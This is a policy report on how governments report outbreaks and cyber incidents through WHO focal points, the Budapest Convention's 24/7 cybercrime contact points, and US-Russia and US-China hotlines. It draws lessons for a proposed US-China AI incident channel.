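Travel bans sometimes reduce infections. McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, used virus genomes to estimate that Canada's measures against five variants prevented about 971,000 cases, with a range of 321,000 to just over a million. Most of the benefit came from the ban on flights from India during the Delta wave. The researchers describe the total as an upper bound if any of their assumptions fail. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*,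 however, found in a worldwide analysis that restrictions failed to prevent undetected spread of the variants, and that in Iraq they came too late to stop the first introductions.

The Canadian researchers found that restrictions worked best when governments imposed them soon after a variant emerged and before it had spread widely. This is a problem for any reporting system, because the earlier a country reports, the more useful a ban is to other countries, and so the harder it is for them to promise not to impose one.

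International law has not protected governments from the economic losses that can follow reporting an outbreak. The International Health Regulations require restrictions to be no tighter than necessary, but more than 30 per cent of governments violated WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola outbreak, according to research that Lencucha and Bandara cite. The Regulations don't bind private buyers or tourists. Kenya lost visitors during that outbreak even though it was far away.

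### Do penalties and rewards change what governments report?

Governments have cited the fear of penalties to justify withholding information for decades. From 1951, international rules required them to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments that failed to do so pointed to the losses suffered by countries that had reported. This fear could have been an excuse, and the best test of whether it affects reporting comes from meningitis in Africa.

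*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports to WHO from 54 African countries. After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Reporting meningitis could therefore make travel harder for a country's pilgrims. The incentive reversed in 1996, when WHO and its partners began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that reported enough cases.

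The share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by an extra 5.0 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule, compared with the earlier trend. It rose by 6.2 points a year under the vaccine programme. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no such changes.

Under the Saudi rule, reporting fell most among countries that had previously reported few cases, which could more plausibly claim to have none. If the cause had been vaccination reducing the disease itself, reporting should have fallen just as much in the countries with the most cases, but it fell much less there. The vaccine programme also brought a standard method of reporting, which probably explains some, but not all, of the later increase. The new method should have helped most in the countries prone to meningitis, but the increase was larger elsewhere.

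The evidence is firmer for rewards than for penalties. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the decline under the Saudi rule shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only weakly significant, while the increase under the vaccine programme remained at 6.6 points. Some decline was likely anyway after the large outbreak of 1987. The researchers caution that their study can't prove cause. It also uses yearly case counts, so it can't be used to estimate how many days an urgent warning would be delayed.

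*Concealing Disease*, which analyzed how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that unwillingness to report, as well as inability, caused delays.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 outbreak investigators between November 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 36 per cent said fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, 41 per cent said the same of fear of media exposure, and half said so of staff shortages. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, most of whom worked outside national ministries, but the results suggest that fear discourages reports well before they reach a focal point.

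Lencucha and Bandara propose a fund for countries that report properly and lose money as a result. The meningitis results support the idea, provided the money arrives quickly. The World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics drew criticism during COVID-19 for paying late and setting overly strict conditions.

### Reports from other sources

WHO's powers also give governments less to gain from hiding an event, because the news may get out anyway. WHO can ask a government to verify reports from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources. If the government then refuses WHO's offer to work together, Article 10 allows WHO to share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough.

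The SARS outbreak of 2003 is the standard example. According to the Transparency Policy Project, phone and internet messages from Guangdong province and reports on ProMED-mail, a private alert service, prompted WHO to question China, which then acknowledged the outbreak. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a 2006 article, cites SARS as evidence that WHO's access to unofficial sources reduces the incentive to hide disease. WHO likewise first questioned China about COVID-19 after a public notice in Wuhan.

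Unofficial sources evidently help to start a conversation, but they have not ended concealment. The delays described in *Concealing Disease* continued after WHO had started using such sources. A rumour can reveal that people are ill, but only someone with access to the patients can supply samples. In 2019, critics accused Tanzania of withholding information about Ebola. The government denied it, and outside reports alone could not settle the dispute.

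People who send reports to WHO also take a risk, because WHO normally has to tell the government where a report came from and may keep the source confidential only when it has good reason. Lencucha and Bandara warn that governments may punish these people. A doctor who expects punishment will probably stay silent, especially in a country with no independent press to cover the story.

### Limits on refusing a request

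The Budapest Convention deals with reluctance differently. It requires countries to preserve data on request, which reveals almost nothing, and Article 29 gives them few grounds for refusing.

Nobody appears to have published a count of refusals, so this rule is hard to test. In 2008 the contact points complained about late replies and unacknowledged emails, which may mean that refusals were rare. It may also mean that reluctant governments find it easier not to answer, since they need legal grounds to refuse but have no stated deadline for replying. The logs may be gone by the time the sender gives up.

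These limits also apply only once another country has asked, so they do nothing to make a government volunteer bad news about itself.

### When confidentiality delays a warning

Confidentiality may encourage a government to report sooner, but it can also keep the warning from people who need it. According to Lencucha and Bandara, a report marked "top secret" reached provincial authorities in China about three days late during the SARS outbreak, reportedly because nobody with permission to open it was available. The city government of Guangzhou later declared too early that the disease was under control, and the public became less careful.

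The response to Omicron shows the benefits of openness. South Africa published information about the variant within days of detecting it, which helped WHO and other countries prepare, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*. Vaccine companies began updating their products as soon as the genetic sequences were available and WHO had classified the variant. An alert that only governments could read would not have reached those companies directly.

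The same would be true of a confidential message about an AI system that someone is using to attack hospitals. The foreign government might learn of it within an hour, but the hospitals would remain exposed until an official passed the warning on.

One solution is for governments to agree in advance to release the information people need to protect themselves at once, and to hold back the rest of a message for a fixed number of days. Hospitals need to know what to look for and how to protect themselves, but not which country reported the problem or whose mistake caused it. Such an agreement would not have spared South Africa, because scientists abroad needed to know where the variant was spreading to judge how dangerous it was. It would work better for a software flaw, which engineers can usually fix without knowing who found it.

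## Why some contact points are used and others lie idle

Between January 2007 and October 2008, the United States' cybercrime contact point sent about 450 requests. Thirteen others sent about 90 between them, and five of those thirteen handled none. Some offices have since become much busier, but nobody appears to have published a newer total for the whole network. A contact point with few requests may be working well, because real emergencies are rare. But police in its own country may also have never heard of it, or have found an easier channel.

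### The count of 2007 and 2008

The best published count comes from the Council of Europe, which collected figures for those 22 months from 14 contact points. Together they sent about 540 requests and received about 480. The United States accounted for more than 80 per cent of the requests sent and more than half of those received. The average for the rest is:

- 540 − 450 = 90 requests from 13 contact points;
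- 90 ÷ 13 = 6.9 requests each over 22 months;
- 6.9 × 12 ÷ 22 = 3.8 requests each per year.

Even four requests a year overstates what a typical office sent, because Bulgaria alone sent 34 of the 90. The median office sent three in 22 months. Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Slovenia neither sent nor received any, although the Armenian and Bosnian contact points had opened only in the summer of 2008.

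The figures for requests received are less reliable. The individual entries add up to about 340, not 480. Lithuania left its entry blank, but it sent only six requests, so it probably did not receive the missing 140.

The offices also counted different things. All of Bulgaria's requests were for preservation, while the Netherlands listed only requests for mutual legal assistance and Italy listed mostly requests to identify suspects. The count leaves out informal advice, one of the jobs the Budapest Convention gives contact points.

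The count also leaves out some busy offices. The United States named Germany as a main destination for its requests, but Germany gave no figures. If the total of 480 is right, the 13 other contact points received about 230 requests from all countries combined, so at least 220 of the 450 American requests must have gone to offices outside the count.

### Busier offices since then

Individual countries reported the later figures at the network's annual meetings. The Council of Europe recorded those for France and Peru in 2021 and those for the Czech Republic and Hungary in 2023.

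| Contact point | Period | Requests sent | Requests received |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | January 2007 to October 2008 | 3 | 8 |
| France | 2021, up to late November | 241 | 115 |
| Peru | Up to November 2021 | About 30 | Not published |
| Czech Republic | 2022 | More than 400 | 50 |
| Hungary | Each year | About 100 in total | |

France's contact point went from one request every two months to more than one a day. France has not explained the increase, but part of it may be requests that used to go through INTERPOL. In 2008 France handled about ten requests a year through its contact point and more than 220 cybercrime requests through INTERPOL. Moving some of the INTERPOL requests to the contact point would make it look much busier without any increase in foreign cooperation.

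The number of requests a contact point receives depends heavily on where companies keep their data. Of France's 241 requests, 101 went to the United States, as did most of Peru's, while Hungary wrote mainly to the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A contact point in a country with few large internet companies may receive almost nothing, however good it is. The number of requests a contact point sends depends more on how many investigators at home know about it and bring it their cases.

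By that measure the Czech office is well known at home. It advises and coordinates the country's other police forces and helps prosecutors with the later request for mutual legal assistance. Hungary trains local investigators and prosecutors to encourage them to use the network. Both countries were presenting at a session on good practice, though, so their figures are probably a poor guide to the average member.

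According to the Council of Europe, the United States told the 2022 meeting that it used to receive far more requests than it sent, but now sent more than it received. It gave no numbers, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2007 and 2008, when it sent about 450 requests and received about 250. Either the balance has changed twice, or the claim and the earlier figures are based on different counts.

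A shared record would settle such questions. Several delegates at the same meeting asked for an application to track requests sent and received. The Council of Europe's recent presentations to the treaty's committee give the number of members, workshops and directory updates, but not the number of requests.

### How often should an emergency line ring?

Romanian officials described their country's traffic in 2008 as "1000+100+10". Each year the police exchanged information with foreign colleagues about 1,000 times, the justice ministry or prosecutors handled about 100 formal requests in cybercrime cases, and the prosecutors' contact point handled about ten urgent requests. If the right proportion of urgent requests is that low, at less than one per cent of the total, then ten a year is normal for an emergency contact point that works well in a middle-sized country.

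Governments that answered a United Nations questionnaire for a 2013 study reported that 24/7 networks handled about three per cent of their cybercrime cases. The study called the networks under-utilised, but three per cent could be far too low or about right. Many cybercrime cases involve no foreign data, and in many others the data are not at risk of disappearing. A more useful figure would be the share of cases with foreign data at risk in which police used a contact point, but nobody publishes it.

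Albania, North Macedonia and Slovenia together had roughly as many people as Bulgaria, yet they sent no requests in 22 months while Bulgaria sent 34. Differences in crime are unlikely to explain the gap.

In the health network, 13 per cent of respondents to the 2019 survey by Packer and colleagues said their country had never notified WHO of a potential international emergency, 12 years after the duty to do so took effect. A small island state may never have had an event that met the criteria. That explanation is less plausible for a large country with busy airports, but the published results don't list the countries in the group.

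Notifications are only part of a focal point's work. Nearly 75 per cent of respondents sometimes or often contacted focal points in other countries directly, for guidance or to exchange information. The Regulations built the network around WHO, so this direct contact suggests that staff find their foreign colleagues useful even when no rule requires them to call. An office that has never notified WHO could still be in weekly contact with neighbouring countries.

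### What one request can be worth

Counting requests gives each one the same weight. The investment fraud case that Serbia presented in 2023 would count as one request sent by Germany and one received by Serbia. In that case, the authorities arrested 16 people and seized apartments, cars and four cryptocurrency wallets, one of which held $1.2 million linked to a suspect in Germany.

Small offices can start large cases too. In July 2023, Brazil's federal police carried out an operation at the request of Cabo Verde's contact point, which had a staff of one less than two years earlier. Türkiye described working with the American contact point on a bomb alert, a situation in which one quick answer may matter more than many routine ones.

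Countries choose which cases to present, and they leave out requests that led nowhere. The Council of Europe's *2020 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2020) reports that Iceland raised the problem of such requests. Some countries asked it to preserve data but never sent the formal request to obtain the data, which then had to be deleted after 90 days. In a count of requests, each of these would count as much as Germany's.

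### Why investigators do not call

The most persistent explanation for low use is that police and prosecutors don't know their own country has a contact point. In 2020, more than a decade after the Council of Europe first warned of this, members still reported that specialised cybercrime units were the main users and that the rest of government knew too little about the contact points. The Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, so a detective investigating a kidnapping could use the network to save a suspect's messages, but one who has never heard of it will probably send a formal request and wait for a reply.

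Distance makes this worse. The American representative told the 2021 meeting that in some newer member countries the contact point is in the capital and officials in other regions are hard to reach. Romania's police address this problem by presenting their country's contact point at events with regional offices and other departments.

Missing legal powers have a similar effect, because foreign investigators have little reason to keep writing to an office that can't get data preserved. Some requests also fail because the data no longer exist. Many countries have had data retention rules, under which telecommunications companies automatically keep certain records for a fixed period. If a company deletes its records after three months, a request about a crime committed a year ago comes too late. The British representative said in 2021 that contact points sometimes wasted time on requests for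 deleted data, and proposed that the directory list each country's retention periods.

The idea had already run into problems two years earlier. The Council of Europe's *2019 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2019) reports that an accurate entry for the United States would be impossible because the country has so many internet companies and they change their policies so often. The Dutch representative preferred that contact points ask each other instead. A rough figure with a date beside it would still help an investigator decide whether a request is worth sending.

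### Easier channels

An investigator with an urgent request may be able to choose between the Budapest network, the G7 network, INTERPOL and the company that holds the data. The company is often the easiest to use. According to the Council of Europe, TikTok told the Budapest network's 2024 meeting that it had an emergency team on duty around the clock and would preserve data if the head of a police unit sent a signed letter in English. Kodex, whose portal lets police send requests to many companies, said it had verified more than 10,000 agencies in 120 countries.

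These portals take work away from contact points, which is a gain where the portals are faster. But Ghana's representative said that registering with Kodex had taken a few months, which is too long for an officer who needs an account the same night. The small server-rental firm in the Saturday-night case probably has no portal. Contact points are most useful when foreign police can't easily reach a company by themselves.

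Investigators can also combine the two routes, as they do in Hungary. They first contact the foreign company, so they can learn whether it has the data, and then send the preservation request through the network. The request gives the company an official reason to keep the data.

Overlap between the government networks mostly makes the counts harder to interpret. Where one office serves several networks, as in Portugal, the label on a request may depend on which directory the sender used. New Zealand was absent from the Budapest network until it joined the Budapest Convention in 2025, but it had relied on the G7 and INTERPOL networks for years, so its absence did not mean that its police were refusing to cooperate.

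Overlap between networks can cause confusion when officials switch channels partway through a case. A reply sent through a different network from the request may reach someone who knows nothing about the case. The 2019 meeting therefore advised members to reply through the channel on which the request came.

### The value of routine traffic

If an office receives ten urgent requests a year and five officers share them equally, each officer handles two, which is too few to remember the procedure or get to know anyone abroad. Romania's three kinds of traffic together came to about 1,110 exchanges a year, or three a day. Staff who handled all of it would get daily practice in checking senders, reading foreign requests and finding the right prosecutor, and would need to learn little extra for an emergency.

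This is a strong argument for giving the emergency line to people who already deal with foreign police, as Estonia does. The British representative argued against this in 2021, saying that a single department for all international requests may dilute its staff's skills and that an office handling only cyber requests works better. The representative added that the choice depends on how many such requests a country has. Estonia partly answers the objection by dividing the work between a general desk and a cybercrime unit. A country with hundreds of cyber requests a year, like the Czech Republic, has enough of them to keep a specialised team practised without giving it other work.

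### A secretariat, templates and meetings

Someone also has to look after the network between emergencies. The Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest, which opened in 2014, does this for the Budapest network. In December 2025 it had 47 staff and seven projects with combined budgets of €40.8 million over several years, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Most of that money pays for training, help with legislation and similar work worldwide. The office does not give a separate cost for running the network, but it must be much smaller.

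The secretariat sends out corrections to the directory, and issued nine new versions in the year to November 2020. Nobody else has much reason to do this, because each government benefits mainly when the others keep their entries correct.

The projects depend mainly on outside donors, of which the European Union is the largest. The United States, another important donor, told the Council of Europe on 28 January 2025 that its funding was "paused", and lifted the suspension on 13 March. An office with several donors can survive a six-week suspension by one of them, but a secretariat whose only donor suspended funding would have had to stop making payments.

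The secretariat also promotes standard request templates, which the treaty's committee agreed in 2018. One is for asking another country to preserve data, and another is for the later request for subscriber information. They set out the minimum facts the receiving office needs and link the two requests so that the second is less likely to be forgotten. The templates are optional, and countries may adapt them.

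Members have accepted the templates gradually. In 2019 some complained that the templates asked for too much information, others said they needed the detail to understand a case, and most offered no opinion, which the Council of Europe took as a sign that few people knew the templates. The United States reported using them in 2021 and Serbia in 2022. The Council of Europe reported that the secretariat presented another template in October 2025, for the emergency requests that the Second Additional Protocol will allow. No one has published a comparison of reply times with and without a template. Templates may mainly help officers who have never written a request before.

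The officers meet every year. The report of the 2019 meeting lists contact points from 40 countries. According to the Council of Europe, 78 countries attended in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 72 in 2025. The Council of Europe's *The eighth Annual Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) puts the 2024 figure at more than 80, but the summary report is the better source because it lists the 59 countries.

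Most participants in 2019 were attending for the first time, because they were new to the job or their country had just joined. So much of the meetings is spent on basic teaching, and offices have to renew their personal ties regularly. The meetings can also help with live cases. In 2024 Chile described a fraudulent trading site that had taken about $100 million from more than 100 victims, and asked whether other countries had found any connection to it.

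Health officials also value contact with colleagues more than documents. In the 2019 survey, 70 per cent of respondents called WHO's knowledge networks very or somewhat useful. Most of those who had used WHO's toolkit for national legislation rated it only somewhat useful or worse. Several respondents said that regional meetings and simulation exercises helped them identify and report events.

None of this proves that a secretariat or a meeting increases use. France's contact point became far busier after the Bucharest office opened, but cybercrime and electronic evidence also grew a great deal over the same years. The G7 network would be a useful comparison if it published its traffic figures.

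### What exercises can improve

Exercise Crystal, WHO's yearly simulation in the Western Pacific, provides the longest record of how a contact network performs when its members practise. For each task, the table compares the earliest result with the best and the latest.

| Measure | Earliest result | Best result | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part, of those invited | 85% (2008) | 96% (2015) | 95% |
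| Reached by telephone | 57% (2008) | 87% (2017) | 60% |
| Joined a conference call | 71% (2010) | 100% (2024) | 100% |
| Notified WHO | 28% (2011) | 100% (2014 and 2019) | 57% |
| Supplied information for other states | 50% (2011) | 100% (2014, 2019 and 2022) | 89% |

Participation has been high for a voluntary exercise, but uneven. It dropped to 67 per cent in 2011, to 38 per cent in 2019, during measles outbreaks, and to 65 per cent in 2022. The 2024 rate was the highest since the invitation list grew in 2016.

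Analysts who reviewed the results concluded that notification, information sharing and conference calls had improved over time. That is true of most years, but it doesn't show that the exercise caused the improvement. WHO invited the whole region, so there is no group of similar countries that never practised to compare with. WHO also trained focal points and helped governments write procedures during the same period. The share that joined a conference call rose from 63 per cent in 2020 to 85 per cent in 2021, when health officials everywhere were regularly using video calls because of COVID-19.

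The telephone result suggests that practice alone fixes little. After 16 exercises, staff could reach about the same share of participants by phone as in the first exercise. Staff can find a wrong number during an exercise, but somebody in the ministry then has to correct it.

Notification in 2024 is more worrying, because offices failed at something they had done successfully the year before. Fifteen of the 35 participants did not notify WHO in 2024. Of those 15, at most four had missed the 2023 exercise and at most three had taken part in it without notifying, so at least eight had notified WHO in 2023. The 2024 scenario was different, and some offices may have judged that it didn't meet the criteria for notification.

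The 2014 exercise tested health focal points together with an overlapping network, the emergency contacts of the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. WHO invited only the 11 countries in the region that then belonged to INFOSAN, and ten took part. The scenario was a food poisoning outbreak caused by a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. All ten countries notified WHO, supplied information and contacted another sector. This is the only exercise in which every participant has done all three.

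The result is encouraging for governments that worry about having too many networks, since the two sets of officials evidently could work together when a task required it. But the stated purpose of the exercise was cooperation between them, so participants knew what to do, and the group included none of the small Pacific island states that make up much of the region. WHO next recorded contact with other sectors in 2016, when it had invited those states too, and 18 of 28 participants made such contact. Because the participants had changed, this figure doesn't show whether the ten were still contacting other sectors.

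## Lines between rival governments

A line between rival governments can be in working order and still fail in a crisis. Chinese staff answered American test calls on a military hotline. But in February 2023, when the US defence secretary called within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to him. The lines with the best records carry routine business or bring officers together on a fixed schedule.

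Cybercrime contact points mostly help each other catch criminals whom neither government wants to protect. When the governments are rivals, the one that receives a message may itself be the suspect, or may be too angry with the sender to reply. The AI incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 will have to work under those conditions.

### The US-Russia cyber lines

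In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three communication links to stop a misunderstood cyber incident from turning into a crisis. The table is based on a White House fact sheet issued at the time, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

| Link | American end | Russian end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | US-CERT's Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical data on malware and similar threats |
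| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Round-the-clock desk at the State Department | Round-the-clock desk at the Ministry of Defence | Formal questions about serious incidents |
| Secure voice line | White House cybersecurity coordinator | Deputy secretary of the Security Council | Direct talks in a crisis |

The nuclear centres already had night staff. They had exchanged arms control notices since 1988, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the specialist blog Electrospaces. By 2016 the American centre dealt with more than 55 governments and international organisations. Using staff who are already on duty saves money, as it does at Estonia's shared police desk.

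The cyber channel then went unused for more than three years. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found that it was first used in 2016, when the United States wrote to Russia about interference in the presidential election. The United States sent the message on 31 October, eight days before the vote. The message drew on a public statement of 7 October that blamed Russia for stealing emails, and mentioned the scanning of state election systems. According to NBC News, it also warned that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace.

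The committee counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The United States followed its first message with technical details. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

Russia's account agrees on the order of events but disputes how useful the exchanges were. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called the first message "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated media reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). He said a request with specific internet addresses arrived only in early 2017, and that Washington never followed up on Russia's "exhaustive answers". If that date is right, the details a technical desk could have checked came after the election.

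The channel successfully delivered messages between the two governments, and both answered them, but it did not stop the interference. The committee reports that Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 emails containing malware to Florida election officials and organisations in the days before the vote, possibly after the hotline message.

A more senior line would probably not have worked better. The United States gave Russia at least five warnings that year. The head of the CIA raised the matter with the head of Russia's security service by phone in August, and Obama confronted Putin in person in September. Both Russians denied it, and Putin denied it again in October when he replied to a written warning. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the administration considered its message delivered once the presidents had met. The administration used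 the cyber line partly because Russia often complained that the United States was not using official channels.

The two governments formed a separate working group on cybercrime in 2021. Khramov said they used it to exchange lists of critical infrastructure before the White House withdrew and closed the channel (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). He later dated the break to March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (TASS, *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*). Both statements are about the working group, so they don't show whether the nuclear centres can still exchange cyber messages.

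Some contact between Washington and Moscow survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 the White House told the Kremlin about President Joe Biden's secret trip to Kyiv a few hours before he left, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023). The message served both governments, because neither wanted Russian forces to hit Biden by accident.

### The US-China cybercrime hotline

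Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a cybercrime hotline in September 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it was meant for urgent problems that officials had failed to resolve in other ways, as a step beyond investigators' ordinary requests to each other.

The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side of the talks, and State Councilor Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side. Their joint summaries don't name the offices that would answer the line.

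The United States and China prepared their hotline slowly but sensibly. In December 2015 they agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should respond, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They held a tabletop exercise in April 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that in June they agreed on a work plan for the hotline and decided to test it before September. They also discussed the 24/7 network that the G7 countries had started, but announced no decision about it.

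That same June, the two sides still used temporary email addresses to contact each other, according to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The two sides welcomed the hotline's launch in December 2016, more than 14 months after the presidents promised it. They said they would "continue to use" it and routinely review its use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

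Neither government appears to have published such a review or a count of calls. The phrase "continue to use" suggests that the hotline had at least been tested. In October 2017, under President Donald Trump, officials said they intended to make full use of the hotline at leadership or working level, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). They hoped to meet again in 2018, but no summary of such a meeting appears to exist. The hotline therefore has no publicly known successes or failures.

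### Military calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a line between their capitals since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008, according to Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). To use the military link, one capital first sends the other a request for an encrypted call or video conference between senior officials. The other has 48 hours or more to respond, though nothing prevents them from talking immediately, according to *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2023).

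| Date | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US reconnaissance plane collided | President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship | Nobody answered, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | US officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack | General Mark Milley reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart |
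| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

The delay in 2009 was within the 48 hours the agreement allows. A naval confrontation can begin and end in that time, so the two militaries could follow their agreement exactly and still fail to talk before it ended.

In 2015 the United States and China added an annex on crisis notification, which commits them to "improve and normalize" the exchange of crisis information over the link, according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute. The annex was in place when China declined the 2023 call. In November 2025 US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to The Watch, so the link agreed 17 years earlier evidently wasn't enough.

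### Regular talks about ships and aircraft

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 relies on meetings, held about twice a year, where American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The American side includes officers from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026), which hosted the May 2026 round in Honolulu. The Chinese navy leads the Chinese side.

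The latest round took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the officers reviewed the past year under the two countries' rules for safe encounters and agreed on the agenda for 2027. Someone who calls during an emergency in 2027 may therefore already know the officer who answers.

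The two governments describe the talks differently. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) said in April 2025 that the talks focused on reducing unsafe and unprofessional conduct by Chinese forces. In a November 2026 statement, the Chinese navy spoke of the stable development of military ties. This supports Godek and Elmgren's argument, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, that such dialogues last when they are regular and narrow and when each side sees some value in attending, though the two sides need not see the same value.

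The talks have a mixed record in emergencies. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that a maritime agreement of the late 1990s, apparently this one, was supposed to let the American commander in the Pacific quickly reach a Chinese counterpart, but "it didn't work." China also suspended the talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. No published study appears to have tested whether the talks made encounters at sea safer.

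### The UN directory of cyber contact points

Rival governments that don't trust each other may still be willing to share a directory of contacts. In 2022 a UN working group open to all member states (the OEWG) agreed to create a global directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents. The directory covers international security, so its contacts are diplomats and technical specialists, whereas the Budapest network's are mostly police officers. The UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair 28 February 2023* (2023) proposed political neutrality and respect for sovereignty as the directory's principles. Russia helped shape the plans. Its proposal and a competing one both suggested that existing regional contact points also serve the UN directory, according to the PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*.

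The directory opened in May 2024 and grew quickly. It had 116 countries by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), and more than 120 by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). That is a little over 60 per cent of the UN's 193 members. The Budapest network took far longer to reach 81 members, but its members must first join a treaty and accept legal duties, while a government can join the UN directory by sending in a name.

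Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reported that most states took part in the first ping test. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs also scheduled a simulation exercise for March 2025. Neither appears to have produced public reply times like the Council of Europe's. The directory is still ahead of many others in being tested at all. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), found that only a few secretariats ran ping tests or similar exercises.

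The working group finished in July 2025, and member states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The directory remained in place, and UNIDIR held an event that October on its "smooth transition" to the new arrangement. The count of more than 120 dates from that handover, so it doesn't show whether governments have kept their entries up to date since.

A UN ping test is also a weaker predictor of whether rivals will answer each other than of whether partners will. A government loses nothing by answering a neutral secretariat, but it may still ignore a call from a country it is in a dispute with.

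### Why calls go unanswered

American officials and scholars have offered three main explanations for China's silences: deliberate signalling, a lack of authority among the staff on duty, and a different idea of what a hotline is for.

Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, argued in 2023 that China closes and reopens channels to show displeasure or pleasure. China's defence ministry supported this view when it gave a political reason for not talking, saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The minister was evidently reachable. The United States does this too. It cancelled its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the same balloon. It had also suspended military contacts in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

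The best evidence that the Chinese staff lacked authority comes from David Sedney, who negotiated the military link for the Pentagon. He told the Associated Press that they answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but when a call was about anything sensitive, they said they would check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to carry bad news to the top. This would explain the day's delay in 2009, but not the refusal in 2023, when the call had reached the minister.

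Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, sees a deeper disagreement about what a hotline is for. American officers regard it as a safety device, while Chinese leaders suspect that it lets the United States provoke them and then talk its way out of the consequences. Green similarly argues that China does not want to make American patrols in the South China Sea easier and prefers Americans to be "anxious and nervous". Cha disagrees with that last point and doubts that China uses unpredictability as a deterrent.

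The 2020 call is a rough test of these explanations. Relations were poor that year too, so if signalling explained everything, China should have refused it. But China's military badly wanted to know that no attack was coming, and Milley was offering that assurance. In 2001 and 2023, the Americans mainly wanted to calm a dispute in which China considered itself the injured party. The pattern fits Glaser's explanation best, though it rests on a handful of cases, and the 2020 call is known only from unconfirmed reports. Most of the testimony is also American, and Chinese views reach the public largely through unnamed sources and official statements.

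Lack of authority is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a government can tell its duty staff in advance what they may accept and confirm. But no procedure can make a minister take a call they think will help the other side.

### Technical desks and leaders' lines

Staff at a technical desk can accept a message without conceding anything. They can confirm receipt, check an internet address and pass the facts on, and routine messages keep them in practice. This can work well even between enemies. The nuclear centres, for example, have carried arms control notices through several crises. But the staff cannot admit that their own government is responsible. When the United States used such a desk in 2016 to deliver a partly political warning, it received a political denial.

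The Electrospaces post argues that this was the wrong channel, because the governments had designed it for technical questions about intrusions that one side might mistake for an attack. A call between foreign ministers would have suited a warning better. But a written message is safer when every word matters, and the leaders' hotline might have looked too dramatic. Rice also saw the cyber line as a way to avoid escalation.

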